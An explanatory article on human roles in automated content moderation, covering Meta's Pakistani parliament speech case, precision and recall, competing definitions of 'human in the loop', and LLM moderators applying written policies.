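# Human Roles in Automated Content Moderation: Design, Review, Appeal and Oversight

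## The moderation pipeline and the people in it

Content moderation means deciding what users may post on an online service and what happens to posts and accounts that break its rules. On the largest services, software makes most of these decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports in *How technology detects violations* that users of the two services post billions of items a day, far more than reviewers could read, and that most removals happen automatically. People still shape the outcome. Some write the rules or label the examples from which the software learns, while others review individual posts, hear complaints or check the results. They differ widely in how much they control. A case from Pakistan involved several of them in decisions about the same post.

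Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) describes a ten-minute video that a small Urdu-language news outlet posted on its Facebook page on 16 May 2023. In the video, a politician from Balochistan, Pakistan, tells parliament that nothing will get better until the country hangs fifty generals and as many politicians, judges and bureaucrats. He compares this to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to calm the floods of the Nile, and he counts himself among the guilty. Users shared the video about 20,000 times.

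Between June and September 2023, Meta's automated systems marked the post as a possible violation 45 times, each time creating a report for review. *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to decide hard cases, describes what happened. Reviewers looked at two of the 45 reports. The first reviewer found no violation, and the second found that the post broke the rule against violence and incitement. Meta would normally have removed the video at that point, but the outlet's account belonged to cross-check, a programme that gives selected accounts' posts a further review before removal. Cross-check is a form of required approval, in which no decision takes effect until a person acts. The video stayed up while it waited for that review. Meta's policy and subject specialists then decided that it broke no rule. The company referred the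 case to the Board, which agreed with the specialists in April 2024.

The first reviewer's answer settled rather little. It closed one report, and another report on the same post produced the opposite answer.

### The steps of the pipeline

The moderation pipeline is the sequence of automated and human steps by which a service detects content, decides on it, acts and corrects its mistakes. Detection comes first. Software marked the speech, but users and outside organisations can also flag a post, and how a post is detected can determine who reviews it. In another case from Pakistan, about a news documentary on child abuse, 67 users reported the post between January 2022 and July 2023. After automated reviews and human reviews by outsourced reviewers, Meta concluded that it broke no rule. A separate Meta system then picked out the same post because it was likely to go viral, and sent it to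 internal staff who knew the language and region. Meta's policy team removed the post, and the Oversight Board later overturned the removal.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human review team. The system handles most clear cases without human review. Meta sends reviewers the unclear ones, where the sentiment is ambiguous or the meaning of an image depends on context, and ranks them so that reviewers see the most severe early. The speech was sent to human review 45 times.

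Human reviewers usually work through a queue of posts, judging them one by one. Meta's *How review teams work* describes routing posts by language and subject, with the option of escalation (passing a case up to a specialist or senior decision-maker). *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), distinguishes staff of outside vendors, who handle large volumes under fixed procedures, from short-term contractors, who tend to work on new or changing rules. Employees with regional or investigative expertise handle escalations, which number in the tens or hundreds, compared with thousands of ordinary reports. On Reddit and Wikipedia, volunteers do much of the reviewing.

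If a service acts against a post, it should tell the user and let them appeal, or ask for the decision to be reviewed. The Pakistani outlet did not need to appeal because its video stayed up. When the Board took the case, the outlet received a message inviting it to submit a statement, but it did not send one.

Measurement is one of two slower steps that work on the system as a whole. People label samples of content, which the company uses to estimate prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks a rule. These estimates depend on how people label the samples. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected labelling. If that is right, the content itself may hardly have changed. Meta also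 says it has begun to use AI for this measurement.

The other slow step is changing the rules. The Board read the speech as allowed under an exception for posts that repeat a threat to inform others about it. In May 2023 this exception appeared only in Meta's internal instructions to reviewers, so the outlet could not have read it. Meta added it to the public rules on 6 December 2023, in line with a recommendation from an earlier Board case. The Board also found the threat figurative, and acknowledged that reviewers working at speed have trouble telling a figurative threat from a credible one. Meta itself found that the speech was political rhetoric only after the case was escalated to teams with more time to consider context.

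In the EU, the law now governs much of this pipeline. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online intermediaries and platforms, sets duties that increase with the kind and size of the service. Platforms must disclose in their terms how they use automated moderation. When they restrict a post, they must send the user a statement of reasons that explains the decision and mentions any automated means, and file a copy in a public EU database. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The DSA does not require a person to review a post before it is removed, but platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise those decisions. Platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose to society and undergo independent audits.

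### How software judges a post

The oldest technique is matching. Software turns an image or video into a short string of characters, called a digital fingerprint or "hash", and compares it with a matching list of fingerprints of banned material. The service does not need to keep the original, and other services can use the same fingerprint. *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) traces the method from YouTube's 2007 copyright system through PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid built in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse, to the database of terrorist material that several large companies announced in 2016. Matching finds only material that somebody has already identified, in the same or nearly the same form.

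For new material, services use classifiers, which are models that score how likely content is to break a rule. Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and this training continues after launch. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that reviewers mark which policy a post violates, and that those marks become training data. Each decision therefore slightly affects how the classifier scores later posts.

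An LLM moderator is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads a written rule, judges content against it and can give reasons. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems and notes that running a large one on every post is often too slow and expensive, so services typically keep it for sarcasm, cultural nuance and other cases that smaller models misjudge. The survey also describes LLMs being used to generate and label training examples, summarise evidence for reviewers, draft explanations for users and test the system for bias.

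Meta's use of LLMs in moderation has grown quickly. In January 2025 the company said it had started using them to give a second opinion on some content before it acted. In March 2026 it announced that it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. By mid-2026 LLMs were handling roughly half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays a Financial Times report. So after a classifier flags a post, an LLM can now do the review that a person used to do.

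A threshold is the score above which a moderation system acts on an item or sends it to a person. For example, if a classifier scores posts from 0 to 1, a service might remove those above 0.95, send those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a queue for human review, and leave the rest alone. Kayyali describes hate-speech classifiers that work this way, with a lower threshold for human review and a very high one for automatic removal. People set these thresholds in advance, and in doing so choose which errors to accept.

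Moderation can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful removal (a false positive) is action against content that breaks no rule, and a missed violation (a false negative) is rule-breaking content that stays up. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, as an example from Meta shows. One image carries a misleading health headline. A second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar along the top. A third looks almost identical, but a two-word change makes its headline true. Software that matches loosely will remove the third image, and software that matches strictly will miss the second.

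Two ratios describe how a system does on each side. Precision is the share of actioned items that truly break a rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system acts on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users post 100,000 items, 400 of them break a rule, and the system removes 320:

| | System removed it | System left it up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 240 | 160 (missed violations) | 400 |
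| Breaks no rule | 80 (wrongful removals) | 99,520 | 99,600 |
| Total | 320 | 99,680 | 100,000 |

Precision here is 240 out of 320, or 75%, and recall is 240 out of 400, or 60%. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, is 99.76%, but a system that never removed anything would score 99.6%. Violations are rare, so almost any figure calculated over all content will look good.

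The same caution applies to the figure Meta publishes as enforcement precision. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items users produced in a quarter. Because this is a share of all content, it can be low even when many removals are mistakes. In the table, wrongful removals are also below 0.1% of all posts, at 0.08%, but one removal in four is a mistake. Meta's precision may be far better than that, but it can't be calculated from the published share without the number of removals.

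Companies that run AI chatbots moderate conversations with similar pipelines. A classifier or an LLM moderator can screen the user's prompt, the chatbot's answer or both, and the system can block a reply or flag an account for people to examine later. Users expect an answer within seconds, so people can seldom review a reply before it appears and must do most of their work earlier or afterwards. Kath and colleagues discuss one design, LLM-Sentry, for catching jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules). People maintain a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and the system checks new prompts against it. When a new kind of attack appears, they add it to the collection without retraining the model. This work closely resembles maintaining a matching list on a social network.

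### Who decides what

The table below sorts the human roles by what the person decides, when they decide it relative to the machine's decision, and how widely each decision applies. In practice, the boundaries between roles are looser, and one employee may hold several.

| Role | What the person decides | When | What one act settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-writer | What the rules forbid, and the exceptions | Before | Many items |
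| Labeller | Whether an example breaks a rule, and which one | Before, when the labels train a model; after, when they measure results | One example directly; many items faintly, through the model |
| List-keeper | Which fingerprints or prompts go on a matching list, and which come off | Before | Every copy or near-copy |
| Threshold-setter | The scores at which the system acts or asks a person | Before | Many items |
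| Flagger | Which item to report; the outcome lies with others | Usually after the machine has let the item through | Nothing by itself; it can start a review of one item |
| Reviewer | Whether a flagged item breaks a rule | During, if the system waits for an answer; after, if it has already acted | One item, sometimes only one report about it |
| Specialist | The answer in an escalated case | During or after, following an ordinary review | Usually one item; many if the answer becomes guidance |
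| Appeal reviewer | Whether an earlier decision stands | After | One item or account |
| Auditor | Whether the system's results and errors are acceptable | After | No single item; many if the service changes something in response |

In the Pakistani case, the people who wrote the rules made the decision that affected the most posts. Their exception for informing others covered this video and any other news report that repeated a threat, whether or not anyone reviewed them. But someone still has to recognise when a written exception applies. Meta's internal instructions contained this one when both reviewers assessed the video, and one of them still found a violation.

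Meta's plans for 2026 would shift people towards the top and bottom of the table. Meta (2026) says experts will "design, train, oversee, and evaluate" the AI systems, while software takes on repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics. The company says it will still have people who review content. People will also keep making a few high-stakes decisions about single accounts. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* names two: the final decision on a user's appeal against a disabled account, and reports to the police where the law requires them.

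## Degrees of human involvement

Companies and lawmakers often describe systems like these as having a "human in the loop", a phrase that could cover nearly every role in the table above. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes two uses that have little in common. Some computer scientists mean an annotator who repeatedly labels the examples a learning system classifies with the least confidence, which changes how the system classifies later cases. Others mean a manager who could, in theory, override a program's recommendation about a job applicant but may never change anything.

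Scholars who define "human in the loop" exactly still disagree about whom it covers. One example is a reviewer who sees a single suggestion from the software, to remove a post, and must accept or reject it before anything happens. Baum and Laux consider this reviewer in the loop because the post can't be removed without them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree, but they would also include anyone else able to intervene in an individual decision, even a supervisor who never does or a clerk who approves everything unread. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, place a person who can only accept or reject one suggestion *on* the loop, the usual phrase for someone who supervises from outside.

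Their reason is technical. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory: a program that pauses at certain steps, puts a question to an outside source and carries on with the answer. Here the source is a person. They write the software as a procedure T and the person's answers as a function f, and ask how much the final result depends on f. A question is "real" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, and stopping the machine does not count as an output. That gives three set-ups:

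- In trivial monitoring the software asks no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- In endpoint action it asks exactly one, and the answer is the output. A reviewer who chooses between leaving a post up, demoting it and removing it works this way.
- In involved interaction it asks more than one. A reviewer might explain a piece of local slang to an LLM moderator, read its revised assessment and then question that too.

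A reviewer who accepts or rejects the system's suggestions is doing trivial monitoring only if a rejection counts as stopping the machine. But rejecting a removal leaves the post up, which its author would surely consider a result. If leaving a post up counts as an output, the reviewer is choosing between two outputs, and the same work is classified as endpoint action.

### Four functions and ten levels

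Engineers who study how people work with machines have long asked how much of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. The scale for choosing an action has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine that decides and acts alone.

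In moderation, gathering means collecting the post and relevant context, such as user reports, comments or the account's history. Analysis covers comparing fingerprints, scoring the post with a classifier and using an LLM moderator to interpret the rule. A person or software then decides whether to leave, demote or remove the post. Software almost always carries out the decision, even when a human reviewer made it.

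Assessing the four functions separately shows differences that a single rating would hide. When a user reports a post and an LLM moderator judges it, a person has done only part of the gathering. When a classifier sends a post to a queue, software gathers and analyses the material, then the reviewer analyses it again and decides what to do. That reviewer may still depend heavily on the software. If the screen shows only a machine translation of one sentence from a ten-minute speech, the reviewer is free to decide but can judge only what the software has gathered.

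Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Meta's reviewers, for instance, see mostly unclear cases, so their work is harder on average than if they saw everything. A scale of this kind is probably more reliable for describing a system's design than for predicting how well its reviewers will decide. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in engineering, accept a colleague's point that these models may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations.

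### Required approval and the power to intervene

Baum and Laux classify people by their causal position, whatever share of the work they do. For a decision process P and a person H, their two main definitions come to this:

- H is *in* the loop if and only if P cannot produce an effective output without H's contribution.
- H is *on* the loop if and only if P always produces an output by default, but H could step in to prevent, modify or override that output, or to change P itself.

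They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The gate is required approval, which held up the removal of the Pakistani video. The switch is a power to intervene. The system decides by default, meaning when nobody outside the process steps in, but a person can stop or change the result. A suggested removal that awaits a signature is not yet "effective", so the person who signs is a gate even if they sign everything.

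The definitions describe a process across all its outputs, but a person's role in a single output can differ. For example, a moderator who can cancel scheduled removals might save one comment out of a thousand. The moderator is as necessary to that outcome as any required reviewer, but the other 999 removals go ahead without any action from the moderator. If the moderator reads those 999 comments too, reading them does not change what happens, though it means someone is ready to stop a bad removal.

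Baum and Laux divide the power to intervene into three forms. Correction during operation, which they call synchronous, is what this moderator does. The person can act before the output takes effect, but need not act quickly. Correction after operation, which they call asynchronous, affects later decisions. For example, a team might read last week's removals, find that the classifier mistakes a slang word for a threat, and adjust the system, but the posts already removed would stay down.

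In Baum and Laux's third form, the anticipatory one, a person decides in advance what the system may do, then looks at how it behaves and revises those limits. The possibility of revision is the main difference between this form and ordinary design. The person must also set the limits for a particular context, while the provider is still running the system. Suppose a small forum rents a classifier from a software company. The company chose the model's architecture once and will never revisit it, so that choice was design. The forum's moderators adjust the removal threshold every month or so, which is human control in Baum and Laux's sense even though the moderators don't act directly on any individual post. Of the three forms, only correction during operation can change a given decision.

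A person's causal position also does not determine how they reach their judgement. Baum and Laux propose a separate test of whether the person could have formed the same judgement by independent means. A reviewer who reads a post in her own language, with the classifier's score beside it, meets this test. One who knows the post only through an LLM's translation and summary does not, and so is a weaker check on that LLM, though both reviewers may be gates.

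### Does the older scale miss a difference in kind?

At level 5 of the ten-level scale, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". On the scale, this is one more step towards machine authority, like the steps before and after it. Baum and Laux argue that it also changes the person's role, because the computer no longer needs approval and will act unless the person stops it, and that the scale does not mark this change.

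In a moderation queue, a classifier may propose to remove a post. Under a level-5 design, the post stays up until a reviewer approves the removal. Under a level-6 design, it comes down after an hour unless a reviewer cancels the removal. If reviewers read every proposal within the hour and judge alike, the two designs remove the same posts. If nobody reads the proposal in time, the post stays up at level 5 and comes down at level 6. This will happen often on large services, which have far more flagged items than reviewers can read promptly. The Pakistani video stayed up because cross-check requires a reviewer's approval before removal. With a veto window of an hour, Meta would probably have removed the speech long before its specialists reached it.

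The difference between approval and veto is real, and it matters more in moderation than in a cockpit where someone is always watching. Describing the scale as silent on this difference is a little strong, because the words "approves" and "veto" make it clear enough, and Baum and Laux grant that every level implies something about who can act. But the scale does not indicate that this step is unlike the others.

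Arrangements that differ in kind may differ little in how much control they give people. A reviewer with a week to veto any of ten proposals has more influence over the outcome than one who must approve a thousand in an afternoon. Baum and Laux accept this. They reserve the term "human oversight" for people who are prepared and able to monitor a system and intervene, and they think a well-placed switch may protect the public better than a gate where someone approves by habit. The term "gate" describes what happens when nobody acts but indicates very little about the quality of the approval, which is why some laws require "meaningful" involvement.

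### Five arrangements

Applying these definitions requires saying where the decision begins and ends. Crootof and colleagues use the elevator as an example. If the task is to move the car to the requested floor, the machine now does alone what human operators once did. If the task also includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and does most of the deciding. Five common moderation arrangements show the same ambiguity.

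**A matching list blocks an upload.** Nobody approved this block, so there was no gate, and nobody could have stopped it in time, so there was no switch that works during operation. Whoever keeps the list sets limits beforehand. Baum and Laux treat emergency braking in a self-driving car the same way: no person can intervene in the moment, but someone can adjust how readily the car brakes. A person may, however, have looked at the original picture before its fingerprint went on the list. If the service requires that check for every listing, that person was a gate for the listing, and it seems fair to say they decided in advance about exact copies. This is harder to say of near-copies, because a loose match would also block the true version of the misleading health headline in Meta's example, which nobody has judged.

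**Software removes a post at once, and a person looks at it only if the user appeals.** No person takes part in the removal, but the appeal reviewer can reverse it. None of the three forms of correction quite fits this reversal. It comes too late to be correction during operation, because the post has already been removed. Correction after operation, as Baum and Laux define it, aims at the system's future behaviour, whereas a successful appeal restores this particular post. It seems better to add a fourth form, the undoing of a past decision on the same item. The reversal could still count as correction during operation if the first removal were treated as provisional and the real decision were whether the post stays down for good, but that description ignores the days the post was unavailable, which matter most when the post is about tomorrow's election. The appeal is also a process of its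 own, in which a person may be a gate. The DSA, for example, does not let platforms decide complaints by automated means alone.

**Software hides a post until a reviewer decides.** A person must make the final ruling, but the software hides the post without anyone's approval. If no reviewer ever looks at it, the author is no better off than if the post had been removed. Under Cross-check, posts stay visible while they wait for review. Both systems count as required approval, but a month's delay keeps the post from its audience only in the first.

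**When a reviewer approves several hundred suggestions in a batch** and nothing takes effect before the click, the reviewer is a gate for every removal, however little attention any post received. Baum and Laux are inconsistent here. They class decisions released only after batch review as delayed correction during operation, but under their definition the review is a gate if the release waits for the reviewer, and a switch only if the batch would go out on schedule anyway. Chiodo and colleagues' account is more helpful here because it separates trivial monitoring, where the reviewer can only pass or refuse the whole batch, from arrangements where the reviewer has more say and can strike out single posts. Neither account measures automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, which a queue of several hundred makes more likely.

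When a flagged post stays up because no reviewer reached it, the reviewer's role depends on what counts as the decision. If the decision is a ruling on the flag, it required a reviewer and has not been made. If the decision is whether the public can see the post, the outcome is that the post remains visible, and a reviewer could have changed that outcome but was not needed to produce it. The outcome affects the author and any victims of the post, even though it would not appear in a count of rulings. People also influenced it indirectly by deciding how many reviewers to hire and how to rank the queue.

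Most real pipelines combine several of these arrangements. For example, a service might automatically remove the posts with the highest scores and queue the next band for review. As a whole, it has no human in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because some removals need no person. It has no human on the loop either, because that would require every default path to end in an output, and the queued posts wait for a ruling. If a company says such a service "keeps humans in the loop", its meaning is unclear unless it specifies which act it is referring to (hiding, removing or restoring) and what happens to a post if no one reviews it.

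### What the person is there for

The reasons for wanting a person in a given position are a separate question. Crootof and colleagues note that more than forty US government policies call for human involvement in algorithmic decisions, but that policymakers rarely specify what the person should do. They list nine possible purposes for involving a person, some harder to justify than others.

The most obvious human role is correction. A person may fix plain errors, adjust a generally sound rule to an unusual case, or counteract a bias in the software. Crootof and colleagues warn against doing without this role, using the example of MIDAS, a program that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find and punish benefit fraud. An audit later showed that 93% of its findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, which is still a very high error rate for a process with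 a human check. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap between the two rates does not measure the reviewers' effect.

An engineer who can switch off a classifier when an update makes it delete ordinary posts provides resilience, the ability to cope with failure, but may never rule on a post. A person can also provide justification by giving the user reasons. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate as AI's part in them grew, although where the data came from mattered far more. The dignitary purpose rests on the view that letting software alone make an important decision about someone treats that person as an object. This view has more force for a decision about an account that holds ten years of family photographs than for one about a spam comment.

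A person in an accountability role answers for the result. A stand-in is there only to show that something has been done about the risks of automation, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop serve this purpose. In a friction role, a person's slower pace holds the system back. A "warm body" is there to preserve a job. A person in an interface role helps others deal with the system, like a support worker who turns a confused complaint into a proper appeal.

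The table applies these purposes to the moderation roles. Rule-writers and several others take no part in individual decisions, so they fall outside the narrow definition of a human in the loop that Crootof and colleagues adopt. The three scholars themselves call that definition misleading because people shape automated systems everywhere.

| Role | Purposes it can serve | What the person needs for them |
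|---|---|---|
| Rule-writer | Justification; correction for unusual cases, through exceptions | Authority to revise the rules |
| Labeller | Correction of errors and bias, through the model | Clear rules and a way to report that they don't fit |
| List-keeper | Correction of errors; resilience | Power to withdraw a bad fingerprint quickly |
| Threshold-setter | Friction, by sending more to people; resilience | Figures on both kinds of error |
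| Flagger | Correction of missed violations; interface, when an organisation reports for others | Somebody who reads the report |
| Reviewer | Correction; friction; accountability; also stand-in and warm body | Time, context and power to change the result |
| Specialist | Correction for unusual cases; justification; accountability | Local knowledge and authority over the outcome |
| Appeal reviewer | Correction of errors; justification; dignity | The user's side of the story and power to reverse |
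| Auditor | Correction of bias; accountability; stand-in, if nobody acts on the findings | Data, and independence from those who run the system |

What a person in the system needs depends on the purpose they serve. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who explains a decision must understand how the system reached it but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, does not need the power to change it. A person whose job is to take the blame only has to be present.

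People can be blamed for decisions they had no real chance to correct. Crootof and colleagues mention sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. The drivers were formally in charge but could do nothing. The same can happen to an outsourced reviewer who has seconds for each post, can't see the conversation around it and has no say over the rule, while the company assures the public that a person made the decision. The researcher M.C. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame that would otherwise fall on the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

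Friction conflicts with correction in a different way. If a person must approve every removal, fewer lawful posts will be removed by mistake, but more threats and scams will stay up while they await review. A service might reasonably accept that delay for political speech but not for known images of child abuse. Protecting dignity can also reduce accuracy. A person may be less accurate than the software on some kinds of appeal, and a service that keeps the person anyway is choosing respect over correct results. Crootof and colleagues think this trade is debatable but possibly worthwhile. They are more critical of protecting jobs under the guise of correcting errors, because doing so hides the alternative of demanding better software. Job protection is further complicated in moderation because part of the work is viewing graphic violence all day.

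Overseeing a system is also in tension with running it. A reviewer who rules on posts all week and then checks the week's results is partly checking their own decisions. Baum and Laux see no contradiction in one person holding both roles, but they expect conflicts of interest and a loss of critical distance. They suggest a separate, higher-level overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions. Where that is impossible, they suggest that the system show people when their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. On a moderation team, this could mean slipping posts already decided by specialists into the ordinary queue.

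## Design roles: rules, labels, matching lists and thresholds

The people who write a moderation system's rules, label its examples, maintain its matching lists and set its thresholds seldom see the posts it later processes. Their mistakes recur until somebody notices, whereas a reviewer who misjudges a post usually harms one user. How far a design mistake spreads depends on which of these jobs it was made in.

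### Rules

A large service has more rules than anyone could apply from memory. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 26,298 words in Meta's content policies, 10,643 in TikTok's, 9,412 in X's and 3,014 in those of Bluesky, a smaller social network. They sorted the text into what each rule covers, the reasons for it, and the details of enforcement. Enforcement details account for 21,288 of Meta's words, so most of the length comes from definitions and exceptions.

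Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify describe in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) how platforms usually work out these details. Policy specialists write principles for the whole platform, then narrower policies for each product, then guidelines for the people who will label or review posts. Those people test the draft on invented cases and report where it fails. A ban on threats, for instance, needs guidance on song lyrics and on jokes between friends, such as "I'll kill you if you tell me how it ends". A gap in the guidelines affects every reviewer who works from them, though a reviewer who is unsure can at least ask.

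On Reddit, volunteer moderators write rules that a filtering tool called AutoModerator applies directly. Each community's moderators write these rules as regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. If the moderators of a concert forum want to stop ticket sales, they could write a pattern that looks for "selling" shortly before "tickets". This will catch some sellers, but it will also catch a warning about a man selling fake tickets at the door, and it will miss "two for Saturday, message me". The moderators could exempt posts that contain "fake", but sellers could then avoid the filter by writing "not fake". Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) note in *Promptimizer* that rules of this kind are easy to interpret but hard to write well and hard to update. A bad pattern harms only the community that wrote it, and any moderator who reads it can work out why it caught a given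 post.

To moderate with an LLM, a service puts its policy into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each post. Palla and colleagues call this policy-as-prompt. It requires neither patterns nor a large set of labelled examples, and a rule-writer can change a rule by editing the policy text instead of waiting for engineers to retrain a classifier.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early version of a cycle for rewriting rules with a model's help. Policy experts write a rule and use it to label a small set of examples. GPT-4 labels the same examples without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model to explain its choice, look for an ambiguity in the rule that could account for the difference, and clarify the wording. They repeat the process until they are satisfied with the results. For example, a rule might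 ban promoting dangerous stunts. The experts allow a clip of a professional rider jumping over a row of buses, but the model flags it because the caption calls the jump amazing. The experts realise that "promoting" could be read to include admiring, so they add a sentence about professional performances.

OpenAI claimed that the method cut the time needed for a policy change from months to hours, but not that it could replace skilled people. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that in the company's own test, well-trained moderators beat GPT-4 in every area, often narrowly, and lightly trained ones did about as well as it did. Models have improved a good deal since. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, detected harmful posts on Bluesky as accurately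 as proprietary ones, with no extra training.

When the model and the expert label a case differently, the rule may be unclear, the model may have misapplied a clear rule, or the expert may have made a mistake. OpenAI's remedy is to clarify the rule's wording. If human reviewers already understood the rule, the new wording helps only the model. Palla and colleagues fear that rule-writers will start to favour rules that models handle well over rules that require a sense of context. This seems a real danger for a rule like "do not mock the bereaved", which would be far easier to enforce as a list of phrases. Their evidence, though, is mostly an analogy with American television in the 1950s and 1960s, when a shared code made local stations more alike.

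Their experiment supports a different worry, that an editor who tidies a policy's punctuation may change which users lose their posts without changing overall accuracy. Working with moderators from a music platform, they assembled 2,115 requests that users had typed to create playlists, each with a human label. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and no violation, and varied the form of the policy while keeping its meaning almost constant. A version with bullet points and sections did best and a wordy one did worst. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate (78.90% and 78.97%) but gave different answers on some of the same requests. Two prompts that each err on 21% of items could, at the extreme, err on entirely different ones.

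Adding substance to a policy helps models apply it, but adding words alone does not. When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to their policy, average accuracy rose, though unevenly across categories. Majumdar and colleagues tested the same thing on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Models given only a short description of each category flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the enforcement details roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high. The details probably helped because a model given only the heading "nudity" is likely to flag a marble statue unless it also has the exceptions.

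The same researchers asked two open-weight models to cite the rules behind their decisions. About 40% of the 177 rules in the prompt were never cited by either model. Some of these may be unnecessary, and others may cover situations that did not arise. Where the models disagreed about whether a post was rude, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. Human reviewers given the same text could easily disagree in the same way.

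Since 2025, open models have been available that apply a policy supplied by the developer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes a policy and a post and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI had trained an internal predecessor by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. The company says it often launches new products with a strict policy, then loosens the policy as it learns about the risks. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model that also accepts a custom policy and can either answer immediately or reason first.

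Some safety models follow a supplied policy badly. Llama Guard, a Meta model that comes with its own definitions of harm, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts, against 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built on. Majumdar and colleagues found that giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. A forum that uses such a model largely enforces the developer's definitions of harm, even if its moderators write different ones in the prompt.

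OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises rule-writers to give a prompt four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria that separate violations from permitted content, and short examples of each. It also advises them to avoid words like "generally", state which rule takes precedence in a conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. OpenAI puts the best length at 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), though the model can handle about 10,000. Meta's policies are more than forty times the recommended length. A service with rules this long has to split or shorten them, and whoever shortens them is making policy. Palla and colleagues point out that this may be an engineer with no training in policy. They propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change and the reason for it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a bad removal came from the wording, the model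 or both.

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) doubt that even a well-written prompt is enough to make a model follow a policy, because the company that built the model has usually given it instructions that take priority. For example, a support forum may want to allow frank talk about self-harm when the company has told the model to be stricter. Neumann and colleagues also expect volunteer communities to lose knowledge. Moderators who apply a rule learn how members understand it, and they use that knowledge when revising the rule. If a model applies the rule instead, moderators stop learning this, and they may keep the prompt secret so that troublemakers can't work around it. Neumann and colleagues conclude that LLMs should only assist human decisions.

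They base this argument on how communities work, and did not follow a community that had made the switch. Part of the loss predates LLMs, since AutoModerator has long applied rules without a volunteer looking at each post. But a volunteer can trace an AutoModerator mistake to a few characters in a pattern, which nobody can do with an LLM's mistake.

People can still steer an LLM filter if the tool helps them. Wang and colleagues built a tool for YouTube creators that summarises a filter's typical mistakes, proposes edits to the written rule and lets the creator choose among them. The tool classifies each batch of comments five times in shuffled order and uses the majority answer, because people find it frustrating when the same comment gets different verdicts. In a three-week trial, all ten creators built working filters. Each creator moderated comments only on their own videos, so they didn't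 have to agree with one another about what to filter.

### Labels

A conventional classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, not on the policy itself. OpenAI explains that the classifier infers the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the labellers read a rule more strictly than its author intended, the classifier learns the stricter reading.

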